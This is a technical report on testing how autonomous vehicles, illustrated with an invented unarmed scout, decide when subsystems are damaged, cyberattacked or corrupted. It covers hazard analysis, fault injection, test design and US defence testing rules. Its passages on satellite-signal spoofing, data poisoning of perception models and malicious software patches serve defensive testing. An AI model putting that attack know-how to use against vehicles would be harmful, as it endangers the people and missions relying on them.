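# Measuring how well autonomous systems decide when their subsystems are damaged, hacked or corrupted

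## What robustness under damage means and who tests it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions while no person is steering it, such as a driverless car, an uncrewed aircraft or a robotic ground vehicle. It consists of subsystems, which are parts with their own function, such as a camera, a radio, a map store or the drive train. Gunfire can break a subsystem, an intruder can feed it false data, and a file it needs can become corrupt. A degradation is any state in which a subsystem does less than it should or works incorrectly, whatever the cause. Testers find out how well the machine decides in such a state by creating a known degradation, setting a mission and recording what the machine does.

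An invented example shows the difficulty. A small, unarmed, uncrewed scout vehicle has eight subsystems: a camera, a laser scanner that measures distances, a satellite-navigation receiver, an inertial sensor that tracks turns and acceleration, a radio, a map store, an onboard computer and a drive train. Its mission is to drive north along a track to a hilltop and watch a road. Halfway there, the position reported by the receiver starts to drift east by a metre every ten seconds. The signal is strong, each position is plausible given the one before, and no warning appears. The route software steers left to correct the apparent error. Seven minutes later the vehicle is about 40 metres west of the track, in a field its orders put off limits. The drift is a silent fault, a degradation that produces plausible but wrong output and raises no warning.

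### From a sensing fault to a bad choice

The scout's software repeats three steps many times a second. It perceives by turning sensor signals into numbers about the surroundings and the vehicle itself. It reasons by fitting those numbers to the stored map to work out where the vehicle is and what lies nearby. Then it selects an action, which the drive train carries out. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same cycle as observe, orient, decide and act, and warns testers that delay, noise, miscalibration or failure at one step can escalate through the rest. A vehicle can therefore fail even though each component passed its own test.

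In the scout, the fault entered at perception, produced a wrong location at reasoning and became visible only at selection, when the route software chose a route that would have been correct if the vehicle had been at that location.

Failures can also start at other points in the cycle. If a damaged drive train can no longer climb a steep bank but the software still assumes full power, the plan fails even though perception is accurate. A poor decision can degrade the next round of perception, for instance by turning the camera into low sun. A slow computer can make a sound decision too late. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree.

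The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres in the United States, has worked on what this means for testers. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, by IDA's Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), divides a system's decisions into setting goals or constraints, defining the current situation, and choosing the next action. For the scout, "watch from the nearer ridge instead" would be a goal, "the vehicle is on the track" defines the situation, and "steer left" is an action. The division matters because the repair depends on where the error began. New steering rules would not help a scout that has the wrong coordinates. Outcomes alone are a poor guide to where an error began, because success or failure doesn't reliably show whether a policy was sound. Porter and colleagues therefore want the system to record its own inputs and outputs, and preferably the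 processing in between.

The origin of the fault only partly excuses the software, though. The inertial sensor registered left turns that a vehicle following a straight track would not make, and the camera showed the track shifting to the right. Software that compared these signals with the receiver's position could have caught the drift, slowed the vehicle and alerted the patrol by radio.

### Words for damage and for coping with it

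The terms fault, error and failure are easy to confuse. Bychkov (2026), in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*, repeats a distinction from an older taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is a departure from what the specification requires. In the scout's case, the drifting receiver is the fault, the wrong coordinates in memory are the error, and entry into the forbidden field is the failure. An error need not end in failure, since a 40-metre offset might do no harm on an open plain. Which term applies also depends on the level of description. A technician at the receiver's manufacturer would call the same drift a failure of the receiver.

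Robustness is how little performance falls under a stated degradation. The natural measure of a vehicle's performance is its mission score, the share of runs in which it completes the mission without breaking a safety or legal constraint. In a hypothetical test, the scout succeeds in 92 of 100 runs when healthy, 90 when it loses its radio and 61 when its receiver drifts. It is robust to radio loss but not to drift, so a claim that it is "robust" is useful to a commander only if it names the degradation.

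Resilience is broader. It is the ability to resist a disturbance, absorb it, and recover from it or adapt to it, so time comes in. Bychkov offers a way to write the difference down. Let $Q(t)$ be the quality of one function at time $t$, $Q_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable quality and $t_0$ the moment at which the disturbance begins. His strong condition is

$$Q(t) \ge Q_{\min} \quad \text{for every } t \ge t_0,$$

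and his weak condition requires only that some finite recovery time $T$ exists, with

$$Q(t) \ge Q_{\min} \quad \text{for every } t \ge t_0 + T.$$

If the scout needs its position to within 10 metres, quality can be defined as 10 divided by the position error in metres, which makes the threshold 1. An error of 5 metres gives a quality of 2, and the 40-metre error gives 0.25. A scout that discounted the receiver early and kept the error within 5 metres would meet the strong condition. A scout whose quality fell to 0.25, but which detected the drift in the eighth minute and had its error back under 10 metres by the ninth, would meet only the weak condition, with a recovery time of nine minutes. The weak condition does not limit how far quality may fall before it recovers, so Bychkov measures the depth of the drop separately. The depth may matter more than the recovery for a vehicle beside a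 minefield. His own examples are calculations about a drone swarm and a computing service, not trials, so they provide clear definitions but no evidence about how real vehicles behave.

Graceful degradation means losing performance in proportion to the damage, and giving up less important functions first. If its computer overheats, a scout that degrades gracefully would stop recording video, then drive more slowly, and keep obstacle detection running for as long as possible. The final step may be to enter a safe state, for example by stopping, returning or handing over to a person. A scout does not degrade gracefully if one broken camera cable freezes all its software, even if the cable is quick to replace.

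In ordinary military usage, survivability is the capacity to avoid or withstand hostile action and remain fit for the mission. Much of it has nothing to do with decisions. For example, an armoured box around the scout's computer improves survivability without changing any choice the computer makes. The scout may also survive an attack without its decisions being robust to the damage. It may come through gunfire with its hull and engine intact, but lose its camera and drive on into a river.

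### How the three causes differ

A false position looks much the same from inside the scout whether an opponent is transmitting counterfeit satellite signals, a bullet has cracked the antenna or a correction file contains a wrong number. Bychkov therefore groups internal faults and cyberattacks into a single set of disturbances, which is reasonable for describing their effect on a function. A tester needs to separate the causes because they differ in timing, in which subsystems they affect together and in what happens after the vehicle responds.

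In a cyberattack, the attacker picks the subsystem, the moment and the size of the disturbance, and has good reason to keep it hidden. A large disturbance can therefore be less harmful than a small one. The simplest plausibility check would reject a jump of four kilometres in the scout's position in one second, but would accept a drift of a metre every ten seconds. Bychkov's framework instead assumes that a stronger disturbance of a given class never causes a smaller degradation, though he notes that the assumption needs checking for composite events. It will often be wrong for attacks designed to avoid detection. The attacker can also react, so once the scout learns to distrust its receiver, the next attack may target the map. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how quickly adversaries find new ways to exploit a system against how quickly its owners can counter them, rather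 than setting a fixed list of attacks it must withstand. Since vehicles of one type share software, one working attack may affect all of them on the same day.

Battle damage is sudden and local. If the scout carries its camera, laser scanner and receiver antenna on one mast, a single fragment can destroy all three. Reliability estimates that assume parts fail independently badly underestimate this risk. If each part had a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission, such an estimate would put the chance of losing all three at one in a million. Battle damage is usually easy to notice, because a destroyed camera sends nothing, but a blow that bends the camera mount by five degrees leaves a sharp, steady picture of the wrong direction.

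File corruption can be an accident, such as a failing memory cell or an interrupted download, or the work of an intruder, and its effects can be delayed. A damaged map tile for the far side of the hill has no effect until the scout crosses the crest, perhaps an hour after it has passed every start-up check. Damage to the file that holds the scout's image-recognition model may be worse, because the file can load normally and then cause the scout to mistake ditches for shadows. A checksum, a short number that software computes from a file to detect changes, only catches changes made after the number was computed, so it misses a file that was wrong from the start. This can happen through data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data that developers use to train or test a model.

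The causes can also combine. A fragment may cut the scout's radio just as an attacker begins to shift its position, so the patrol that might have noticed the shift hears nothing from the scout.

### What a system can do and what it will not do

Testing for damage does not fit well with the usual practice of military testing. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, an IDA conference briefing on test and evaluation, observes that testers have historically put more effort into establishing what a system can do than into confirming what it will not do. He calls the first performance and the second robustness. Testing of safety-critical systems puts more emphasis on robustness, and he considers autonomy closer to those systems.

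One successful climb shows that the scout can reach the hilltop, but no number of successful climbs shows that it will never enter the forbidden field, because the next run may combine terrain, damage and timing in a way nobody has tried. If each of the scout's eight subsystems could be healthy, dead or silently wrong, there would be $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible states, even before counting differences in severity, time of onset or mission.

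Tate argues that the standard ways of handling such numbers are not enough on their own. Testers cannot cover every state. Statistical designs that sample a few points and fill in the rest assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them, but autonomous software may behave quite differently at two nearby points. The scout might cope with a drift of one metre or ten metres every ten seconds, but fail at three. A monitor that watches the software during the mission and intervenes adds interactions that also need testing.

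His alternative is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for use in a specific setting. Part of the evidence would concern how the software reaches its choices, because correct reasoning, unlike luck, carries over to situations that nobody tested. If testers can show that the scout stayed on its track because it compared the receiver with the inertial sensor, they have grounds to expect the same under a faster or slower drift. They have no such grounds if the scout stayed on its track only because a fence blocked its way.

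Tate also proposes a single case for safety, security and reliability together, though he acknowledges that he offers no proof that this would be easier or more efficient. The example of the drifting receiver gives the idea some support. The drift is a reliability problem if a component is ageing and a security problem if an opponent is transmitting, and either way it becomes a safety problem at the edge of the field. If three teams examined it separately, each could assume that another was handling it.

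British guidance is similar. Dstl advises developers to collect evidence that a system is trustworthy and also to try to make it misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds no bad behaviour has not searched hard enough. It also warns that test results apply mainly to the combination of algorithm, data and computing hardware that was tested, so a change to any of them calls for new tests. Damage is an unplanned change to that combination, so by this reasoning the scout's good record when healthy is rather weak evidence of how it will perform with a failing computer.

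### Who tests, and under which rules

Three groups do this testing in the United States. Developmental testers work with the engineers during development and check the system against its technical requirements. Operational testers have the intended users operate a near-final system in realistic conditions, and judge whether it is effective and suitable. Live-fire testers examine how well a system withstands attack and, for a weapon, how much damage it does. With the scout, a developmental team might feed a false position into the receiver on a bench, and an operational team might check whether the patrol notices that the vehicle has wandered off course.

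The rules for these groups come from different documents. Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) has governed operational and live-fire testing, replacing the parts of an older instruction, DoDI 5000.89, that covered those subjects. Weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention also fall under DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires testers to verify that the weapon is resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace and that any artificial intelligence (AI) in it is robust "according to design requirements". A system can therefore pass without tolerating a drifting receiver if nobody wrote that tolerance into the requirements. The directive does not apply to an unarmed scout, but the Department of Defense recommends its principles as good practice for all autonomous systems.

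The most specific text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Several of its duties bear directly on degraded machines:

- Testers must evaluate an AI model as part of the whole system, including the consequences of potential errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities.
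- They must join the live system with simulation in order to explore failure states safely and to learn how effective and survivable the system is in degraded states.
- They must keep a set of test data from the developers, and that set must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.
- Their plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, with data poisoning as one example.
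- Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned data and inputs crafted to deceive it, so the term covers a good deal more than gunfire.

Operational testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The scout's test therefore includes how the patrol responds to the drift.

The manual largely leaves open how to measure robustness under damage. Its glossary has no entry for robustness, resilience or survivability. The closest entry is "reliable", which includes withstanding errors and recovering quickly from interruptions. The performance measures it names for AI models are mainly accuracy, precision and recall, which all describe how often a model classifies things correctly. None of them measures whether the scout chose well after its receiver went wrong. Testers must therefore examine degraded states with little official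 help in scoring the decisions they see.

The manual's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. The Department of Defense concentrates it on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", and promises an update when test procedures for them mature. Supervised learning is the usual way to train an image recogniser, while reinforcement learning is a common way to train software that selects actions, so the exclusion especially affects the decision-making step. The manual covers a scout vehicle with a learned image recogniser and hand-written route rules, but it would not cover the route software if that were trained by reinforcement learning or replaced by a language model. The 2025 guidebook for developmental testers has no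 such exclusion in its statement of scope.

Manual 5000.101 appears to have remained in force until at least July 2026, when it was still among the five manuals on *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the page of its issuer, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Everstine, in *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*, reported that the defense secretary had ordered a significant reduction of the office in a memorandum of 27 May 2025. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, officials planned as of March 2026 to revise the department's weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The department, which now issues documents as the Department of War, had already added a separate manual on developmental testing against cyberattack in February, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). It is unconfirmed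 whether the wider revision has changed Manual 5000.101, so testers should check the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, before they cite it.

Outside the United States, the Dstl guide explains how to build confidence in a system but imposes no duties comparable to the American manual's. The broadest international text is a 2023 political declaration on military AI and autonomy. By the Department of Defense's count, 58 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but Russia, China and India have not. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Civilian engineering has older precedents, such as SAE JA1002, a 2004 software reliability standard cited by Tate. Under that standard, developers build the evidence and argument for reliability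 while they are making design decisions, rather than afterwards to justify a finished product.

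## Choosing which degradations to test

A test team can keep its list of degradations finite by starting from the outcomes the mission cannot accept and working back to the subsystem states that could produce them. Starting from causes would make the list endless, because there is always another weapon, another way into the network or another way for a file to become corrupted. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out a four-step method for working backward from outcomes, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

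### Working back from a loss

In step one, analysts name the losses. A loss is damage to anything the system's stakeholders value, so a failed mission can count as well as an injury. For the invented scout vehicle, the team might choose injury to a person, loss of the vehicle and failure to observe the road. The handbook advises analysts not to name components or causes at this stage, and to write down any loss they exclude.

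The team then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The scout has three:

- The vehicle enters ground that its orders put off limits.
- The vehicle comes too close to a person or an obstacle.
- The vehicle is not in position to watch the road when the patrol needs it.

"The receiver drifts" is one cause of entering forbidden ground, so it does not belong here. Naming it this early would draw attention away from other causes. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the vehicle must stay off forbidden ground". A constraint can also state what must happen once a hazard has occurred, such as "the vehicle must detect that it is on forbidden ground and stop". This gives testers something to score after the first mistake.

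The second step is to draw a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The patrol sends orders to the scout's route software, which sends steering and speed commands to the drive train. Positions, images and wheel speeds travel the other way. Each controller in the diagram has a process model, which is its internal picture of the vehicle and the surroundings, and a control algorithm, which selects commands based on that picture.

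In step three the team asks when each command would create a hazard. A command can be hazardous if it is missing, if the controller gives it at all in a certain situation, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. The scout's stop command is hazardous if it is missing when a person steps onto the track, if it comes in the middle of a rising ford, if it comes two seconds late, or if the brakes release too soon on a slope. Each entry must describe the true situation, not the software's estimate of it. "The route software commands a left turn while the vehicle is on the track beside the forbidden field" is a good entry. Adding "because it computes a position too far east" would limit the entry to one cause and exclude other causes of the same turn.

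Step four is to find those causes. The controller may have failed, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. A process model goes wrong when information is false, misread, late, absent or never provided for in the design. For the left turn, this step gives degradations to test in five subsystems. The receiver may be drifting. The stored map may show the track 40 metres west of its real place. A slow computer may still be using a position from before the last bend. A false radio order may have put a waypoint in the field. Damaged steering may pull the vehicle to the left even when the command is correct.

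Some scenarios involve no broken parts. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's wheels lock while it is still moving, and the wheel-speed sensor correctly reports zero. Braking software that treats zero as "stopped" then fails to brake. Because the search for scenarios is open-ended, beginners often get stuck at this step, and reviewers cannot easily see what is missing. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios to help with both problems.

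The Department of Defense includes STPA among its recommended methods for testing autonomy and cites Bowers and Thomas's analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun its test flights. The analysis found 50 further safety-critical issues, including that the manoeuvre for handing control safely back to a person might be unsafe, and led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence that STPA beats other methods, since the department reports no comparison with a second team given the same time but using a different method. The department also warns that the quality of results depends heavily on the analysts' skill and on the experts who take part.

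STPA's diagram shows commands and information but usually not which parts sit next to each other or how a fire would spread. This omission matters for any vehicle that people shoot at. The scout's camera, laser scanner and receiver antenna would appear as three separate sources of information even though one mast carries them all. The team therefore needs a second drawing that shows where each part sits, where its cables run and what supplies its power.

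### Adding the attacker

The security version, STPA-Sec, keeps the first three steps unchanged, because a vehicle in the forbidden field is a hazard whoever put it there. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue for focusing the analysis less on threats and more on the system structure that lets them do harm. In step four, the team also asks how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read each piece of information, and whether an adversary could have planted the flaw in the control algorithm.

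In the left-turn example, an attacker could, among other things, counterfeit satellite signals, edit a map tile or cut the receiver's power line. Nearly all such attacks lead to subsystem states that the safety analysis had already found, so considering attackers adds many causes but few new states.

Designers can use the method before there is anything to test. *A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020) applied it to the early security requirements of a small uncrewed aircraft. Testers can use the same analysis to write tests for a finished vehicle. *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems* (Beling, McDermott and colleagues, 2021) does this through FOREST, a framework for testing resilience, in which testers emulate each loss scenario and count how often the system senses it. The paper notes that testers can run many standard tests by changing the environment,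 but must change the system's internal states to test resilience.

### Describing each degradation by its effect

Changing an internal state is easier if the list of degradations describes effects rather than causes. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) presents a hazard analysis that separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so that accidents and attacks fit into one scheme. Four effects are enough for a first list: a subsystem can be lost, intermittent, slow, or wrong without warning.

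The invented scout's eight subsystems need regrouping for test planning. The satellite receiver and the inertial sensor become one navigation subsystem because both help locate the vehicle. The perception model file, which holds the image recogniser, becomes a separate subsystem because it can go wrong while the computer that runs it works properly. The laser scanner appears under its usual name, lidar.

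| Subsystem (invented scout) | Lost | Intermittent | Slow | Wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No image | Image drops out on bumps | Frames arrive two seconds late | Bent mount shows the wrong direction |
| Lidar | No distances | Scans drop out when the mast shakes | Scans arrive late | Distances read 10 per cent too long |
| Navigation | No position | Position comes and goes | Position lags behind the vehicle | Position drifts east |
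| Map store | No map | Some tiles fail to load | Tiles load after the vehicle needs them | A tile shows a track where there is a ditch |
| Perception model file | File will not load | Recogniser crashes on some images | Each image takes seconds to process | Recogniser labels ditches as shadows |
| Radio | No link | Link drops behind ridges | Orders arrive 30 seconds late | A false order looks genuine |
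| Main computer | No output | Random restarts | Overheating cuts its speed | Memory errors alter results |
| Drive train | No movement | Power cuts out | Brakes respond late | Vehicle turns less than the steering sensor reports |

Each cell still covers a wide range, so a test description also needs the severity, onset, duration and mission phase. The drift from the report's opening example would read "navigation, wrong without warning; one metre east every ten seconds; gradual; lasting to the end of the run; during the climb". The phase can greatly change how much a fault matters. Losing the radio is a nuisance on the climb but serious on the hilltop, where sending reports is the purpose of the mission.

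Testing an effect once for several causes reduces the number of tests needed. The route software receives the same false position whether the cause is an attack, damage or a bad file, so one test of its first response can cover all three.

The shortcut of reproducing only a fault's effect on one component fails when the cause would also affect other components. Beling and colleagues illustrate resilience with a compromised GPS receiver, which the system detects by comparing two GPS units before it switches to inertial navigation. A tester who corrupts one unit will see this defence work. A counterfeit signal broadcast from a nearby hill would have the same effect on that unit, but it may reach both units and give them the same wrong position, in which case comparing them would not reveal the attack.

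A list of degradations that omits their causes also fails when an attacker chooses the timing or the combination. Losing position for ten seconds is harmless on an open plain, but an attacker can wait until the vehicle reaches a bend beside a minefield. Random errors in position and map will usually disagree, so the software has a chance to notice them, but an attacker can shift both the position and the track on the map by 40 metres so that the errors agree. No fixed entry on the list can represent an attacker who adapts. Testers should therefore record the cause of any entry that depends on timing, matched errors or adaptation, and run it separately from the accidental version.

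### Ranking the list by its effect on the mission

STPA does not rank its entries by importance, and the Department of Defense notes that it does not directly produce probabilities or severities. A mission-based cyber risk assessment fills part of this gap. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) defines it as a process that identifies, estimates and prioritises risks according to what cyber effects on a system would do to the missions it serves. The assessment comes late in planning because it uses the results of the other five recurring planning activities that the Department of War lists for cyber testing: requirements, threat assessments, a survey of the routes by which an attacker could get in, an analysis of which functions are critical, and earlier test results.

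Standard works through an invented emergency-vehicle network. Analysts give each route into it a technical rating from 1 to 5 for how feasible an attack is, and a threat rating from 1 to 5 for how skilled the known adversaries are. The vehicle's internal data network gets a technical rating of 4 and a threat rating of 5. It cannot check who sent a message, but an attacker needs physical access or a sophisticated remote technique. A USB port has a technical rating of only 1, because staff have disabled it and filled it with epoxy, and a threat rating of 4. The supply chain for the vehicle's communication units scores 5 on both. The analysts then trace the effects of a successful attack. They rate the impact of cutting off navigation data as high, because the network could no longer show where its vehicles are.

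The judgements can come from a Cyber Table Top. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) describes this as a discussion exercise resembling a wargame. It produces a list of possible weaknesses, ways to exploit them and the resulting mission impacts. The ratings are expert opinions expressed as numbers, so arithmetic on them can mislead. Multiplying the USB port's ratings gives 4, the same as for a route rated 2 and 2, even though somebody might use that route and nobody can use the port.

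Suppose the scout's team rates three entries for mission impact, feasibility and threat, again with invented numbers. Silent navigation drift scores 5, 4 and 5. A lost radio during the climb scores 2, 5 and 5, and a silently wrong map scores 5, 2 and 3. Multiplying the ratings puts the radio (50) above the map (30), even though the scout can finish its climb without a radio and a wrong map can send it into a ravine. It is safer to sort by mission impact and use the other ratings to break ties. This puts navigation first, the map second and the radio third.

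The assessment covers only cyber effects, so the team needs a substitute for the threat rating when it ranks other causes. It could use how exposed the part is for gunfire, and how often files of that type have arrived damaged for accidental corruption.

This ranking conflicts somewhat with STPA, which assumes the worst case and keeps a hazardous command on the list even when a safeguard exists. The ranking gives credit for safeguards, as the score for the epoxied port shows. Testers can use both if they use the ranking to choose which entries to run first and most often, and give a written reason for removing any entry.

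### Why a standard design hides faults

The invented scout has eight subsystems with four degraded modes each, which gives 32 single faults. The number of combinations grows quickly:

$$\binom{8}{2}\times 4^2 = 448 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{8}{3}\times 4^3 = 3{,}584 \text{ triples}.$$

Each subsystem has five possible states, including the healthy one, so the vehicle has $5^8 = 390{,}625$. At ten minutes a run, testing each state once would take more than seven years of continuous testing. Random sampling does not solve the problem. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) points out that the right distribution to sample from is probably unknown for such systems, even without an adversary.

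Combinatorial testing is the usual way to handle this many combinations. It assumes that most failures are triggered by one setting or a combination of two. A pairwise design is a small set of runs in which every state of each subsystem occurs with every state of every other subsystem at least once. In a balanced design, each of these pairs occurs equally often. For eight subsystems with five states each, 50 runs are enough for a balanced design, with each pair occurring twice.

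This works well for software settings such as language or screen size, where every value is normal. It works badly when four of the five values are faults. Each subsystem is healthy in only a fifth of the runs, so the average number of degraded subsystems in a run is

$$8 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 6.4.$$

The design therefore concentrates on badly damaged scouts. Only 481 of the 390,625 possible states, or about 0.1 per cent, have two faults or fewer, and those are the states in which the scout still has real choices.

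Some faults also hide the effects of others. The drive train is lost in 10 of the 50 runs and the main computer in 10, with both lost in 2, so the scout cannot move in 18 runs once the faults begin. Those runs count towards coverage of every other pair of faults but reveal almost nothing about them. Similarly, a lost camera hides a corrupted perception model, because there are no images to misread. When a run goes wrong in an interesting way, about six faults could be the cause. The design can also make bad software look good, because stopping is usually right when six of the eight subsystems are degraded. A scout that stops at the slightest fault would therefore appear to make good decisions.

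The remedy is to cap the number of simultaneous faults, but this requires many more runs, because the design needed few only when each run combined many faults. A run with all eight subsystems degraded covers 28 pairs of faults, while a run with two covers one, so testing every pair would take 448 runs with a cap of two. A cap of three would still require at least 150, since each run covers three pairs. The team should therefore test all 32 single faults and add only those pairs that have a reason to occur together.

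The scout's second drawing and its threat assessment supply the reasons:

- **Shared location:** the mast carries the camera, the lidar and the navigation antenna, which makes three pairs of subsystems.
- **Shared power supply:** one converter feeds the radio and the main computer.
- **Shared cause:** one software update delivers both the map and the perception model file, and one jammer can disrupt both navigation and radio.

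These are 6 of the 28 possible pairs of subsystems. Each pair has 16 combinations of modes, which gives 96 double faults. The team adds one more double fault, a false position and a false map that agree with each other, and one triple fault, the loss of everything on the mast. Together with the 32 single faults and a healthy baseline, the list has 131 states.

This choice is open to challenge because, according to Leveson (2019), the assumption that interactions can be examined in pairs no longer holds for tightly coupled, software-intensive systems. The mast is an obvious exception to that assumption, but there may be others that don't appear in any drawing. Automated search can look for some of them in simulation.

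Pairwise design is still useful for the conditions around a fault, which rarely mask one another. If each single fault can occur with three severities, two types of onset, three durations and four mission phases, it has 72 versions, or 2,304 across all 32 faults. Twelve versions per fault are enough to pair every value of each condition with every value of the others, which reduces the total to 384 before repeats.

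### Faults that reach the whole fleet

The list so far covers degradations in a single vehicle, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a force. Ten scouts with the same corrupted perception model will all misread the same ditch, whereas human drivers make different mistakes on different days.

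The average number of failures does not show the risk of losing every vehicle at once. Suppose each of ten scouts has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a mission. On average half a scout fails per mission, whether the failures are independent or come from one shared fault. But the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion if the failures are independent, and one in twenty if they come entirely from a shared fault. Testing a single scout can estimate the 5 per cent but cannot show whether the fault is shared, in which case sending a second scout as a backup would add nothing.

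The list should therefore mark each entry where a single event could affect every vehicle. For the scout, these are the map store, the perception model file, the main computer's software, any radio key that the vehicles share, and navigation when a jammer or false signal covers the whole area. Standard's supply-chain test shows how to test such an entry. Testers put malicious code into a software patch, deploy it to the vehicles' communication units, check whether the system detects the code's behaviour, and then simulate a catastrophic failure of the compromised units.

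For marked entries, testers should run several vehicles with the same fault at once, at least in simulation. This can reveal decisions that work for one vehicle but fail when others share its fault. A scout that detects a possible error in its position might check it against a neighbour's, which is wrong by the same amount, and treat the match as confirmation. Ten scouts that each correctly decide to return to base may block the only gate.

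### Writing down what is left out

Cutting 390,625 states to 131 is defensible only if readers can see what went. The scope statement should give the number and type of exclusions, a reason for each that a critic could dispute, and the changes that would reopen the question. One for the invented scout could read:

> We tested the scout healthy and in 130 degraded states: 32 single faults, 97 double faults and one triple fault. For faults that one event could cause in every vehicle, we also simulated ten scouts together. We did not test 351 other double faults, because we found no location, power supply or cause that the two faults shared. We left out 3,583 triple faults and all 386,560 states with four or more faults, because faults in such states hide one another and the vehicle has few choices left. We have no evidence about how it behaves in those states. We also did not test attackers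 who change method during a run, because our equipment replays fixed attacks, or damage to the patrol's own radio or display, which another team is examining. We did not consider the capture of secret data from an abandoned vehicle, because the programme office excluded it. This list applies to the current software, map format and mast. A change to any of them, or a report of a new kind of attack, requires a new analysis.

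## Reproducing cyberattack effects and file corruption

The invented scout's team needs a way to put a working vehicle into each of the 130 degraded states on its list on demand. The usual technique is fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce a degradation and observe the response. They can inject it into the data from a sensor, the messages between software modules, the files the vehicle stores, or the computing resources that run everything else. Where they inject it matters because the fault tests only the software that comes after that point. A false position fed into the receiver's output goes through the checks that might catch it, but if the team writes the same position into the message that reaches the route software, it bypasses those checks and learns only what happens once they have failed.

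### Four places to inject a fault

Testers degrade sensor data by altering the measurements before the perception software reads them. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real computing hardware to a simulated road. Its testers delay the time stamps on sensor readings and count a frame as dropped if the delay exceeds the perception model's tolerance. They imitate a misaligned sensor by changing the figures for its position and direction, so testers could reproduce the effect of a bent camera mount without damaging one. The log needs both the true and altered readings, with times. These tests show whether the software detects and handles bad input, but not whether real damage or a real attack would produce that input.

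Testers intercept a message between modules and then change, delay, repeat or drop it. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), by Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, describes an earlier project that found bugs in 17 autonomous systems by inserting exceptional values into messages at random moments. Rubaiyat and colleagues instead used a hazard analysis to decide where and when to inject faults. For the scout, that would mean sending the false position just as the vehicle reaches the bend beside the forbidden field. The log should record the message as sent, the message as received and the action that followed. This test shows how the route software acts on a given belief, whatever caused it.

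For stored files, testers swap a map tile, a configuration file or a set of model weights for an altered copy. They need to log which version was on the disk, which version the software loaded, the result of each check and when the software first used the altered part. The test can show whether the checks catch the change and, if they don't, whether it affects the vehicle's decisions.

Computing faults take away processor time or memory, restart a program, or flip bits inside the processor. The *FaultGene* rig flips bits using two existing tools, one for the main processor and one for the graphics processor, and lets the errors spread through the driving software. Testers should log processor load, restarts and the age of each piece of data when the software uses it. They can then see whether decisions still arrive in time, and whether an overloaded scout stops recording video before it stops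 detecting obstacles.

Testers must log when each fault began and whether it took effect, wherever they injected it. They should also log the software's internal processing, as Porter and colleagues advise. The Department of Defense recommends this too, and calls it cognitive instrumentation. These records help testers tell a coding error from a weak algorithm, poor training data or a hardware problem. But this logging can produce more data than a team can analyse, and the data may still not explain what a learned component did.

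### Early experiments with self-driving cars

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first tools for testing a whole driving system this way. The team tested a neural network that had learned by imitation to drive from a single forward camera, using CARLA, an open driving simulator. AVFI could corrupt sensor data, imitate hardware faults, disturb the timing of messages and add noise to the network's weights. It reported the share of missions completed in a fixed time, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between injecting a fault and the first violation.

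The clearest result was that violations per kilometre rose significantly when the tool delayed the network's commands to the car. The simulator ran at 15 frames a second, so even a 30-frame delay was only two seconds. Sensor faults made the mission success rate more variable. These were preliminary results for one simple driver. AVFI's success rate is also more lenient than the mission score used here, because it would count a car that drove along the kerb but arrived on time as a success. The success rate therefore means little without the violation counts.

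Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) thought that such simple driving systems, with few sensors, did not represent a production car, so in *Kayotee* they tested Nvidia's own driving software. They flipped bits in the graphics processor, altered variables passing between modules, and corrupted the final commands to the car. Comparing these levels shows where errors stop spreading, since a flipped bit may never change a module's output, and a wrong output may never change the steering. Corrupting the final command bypasses the software's decision, so it tests only how much error the car and the surrounding traffic can absorb.

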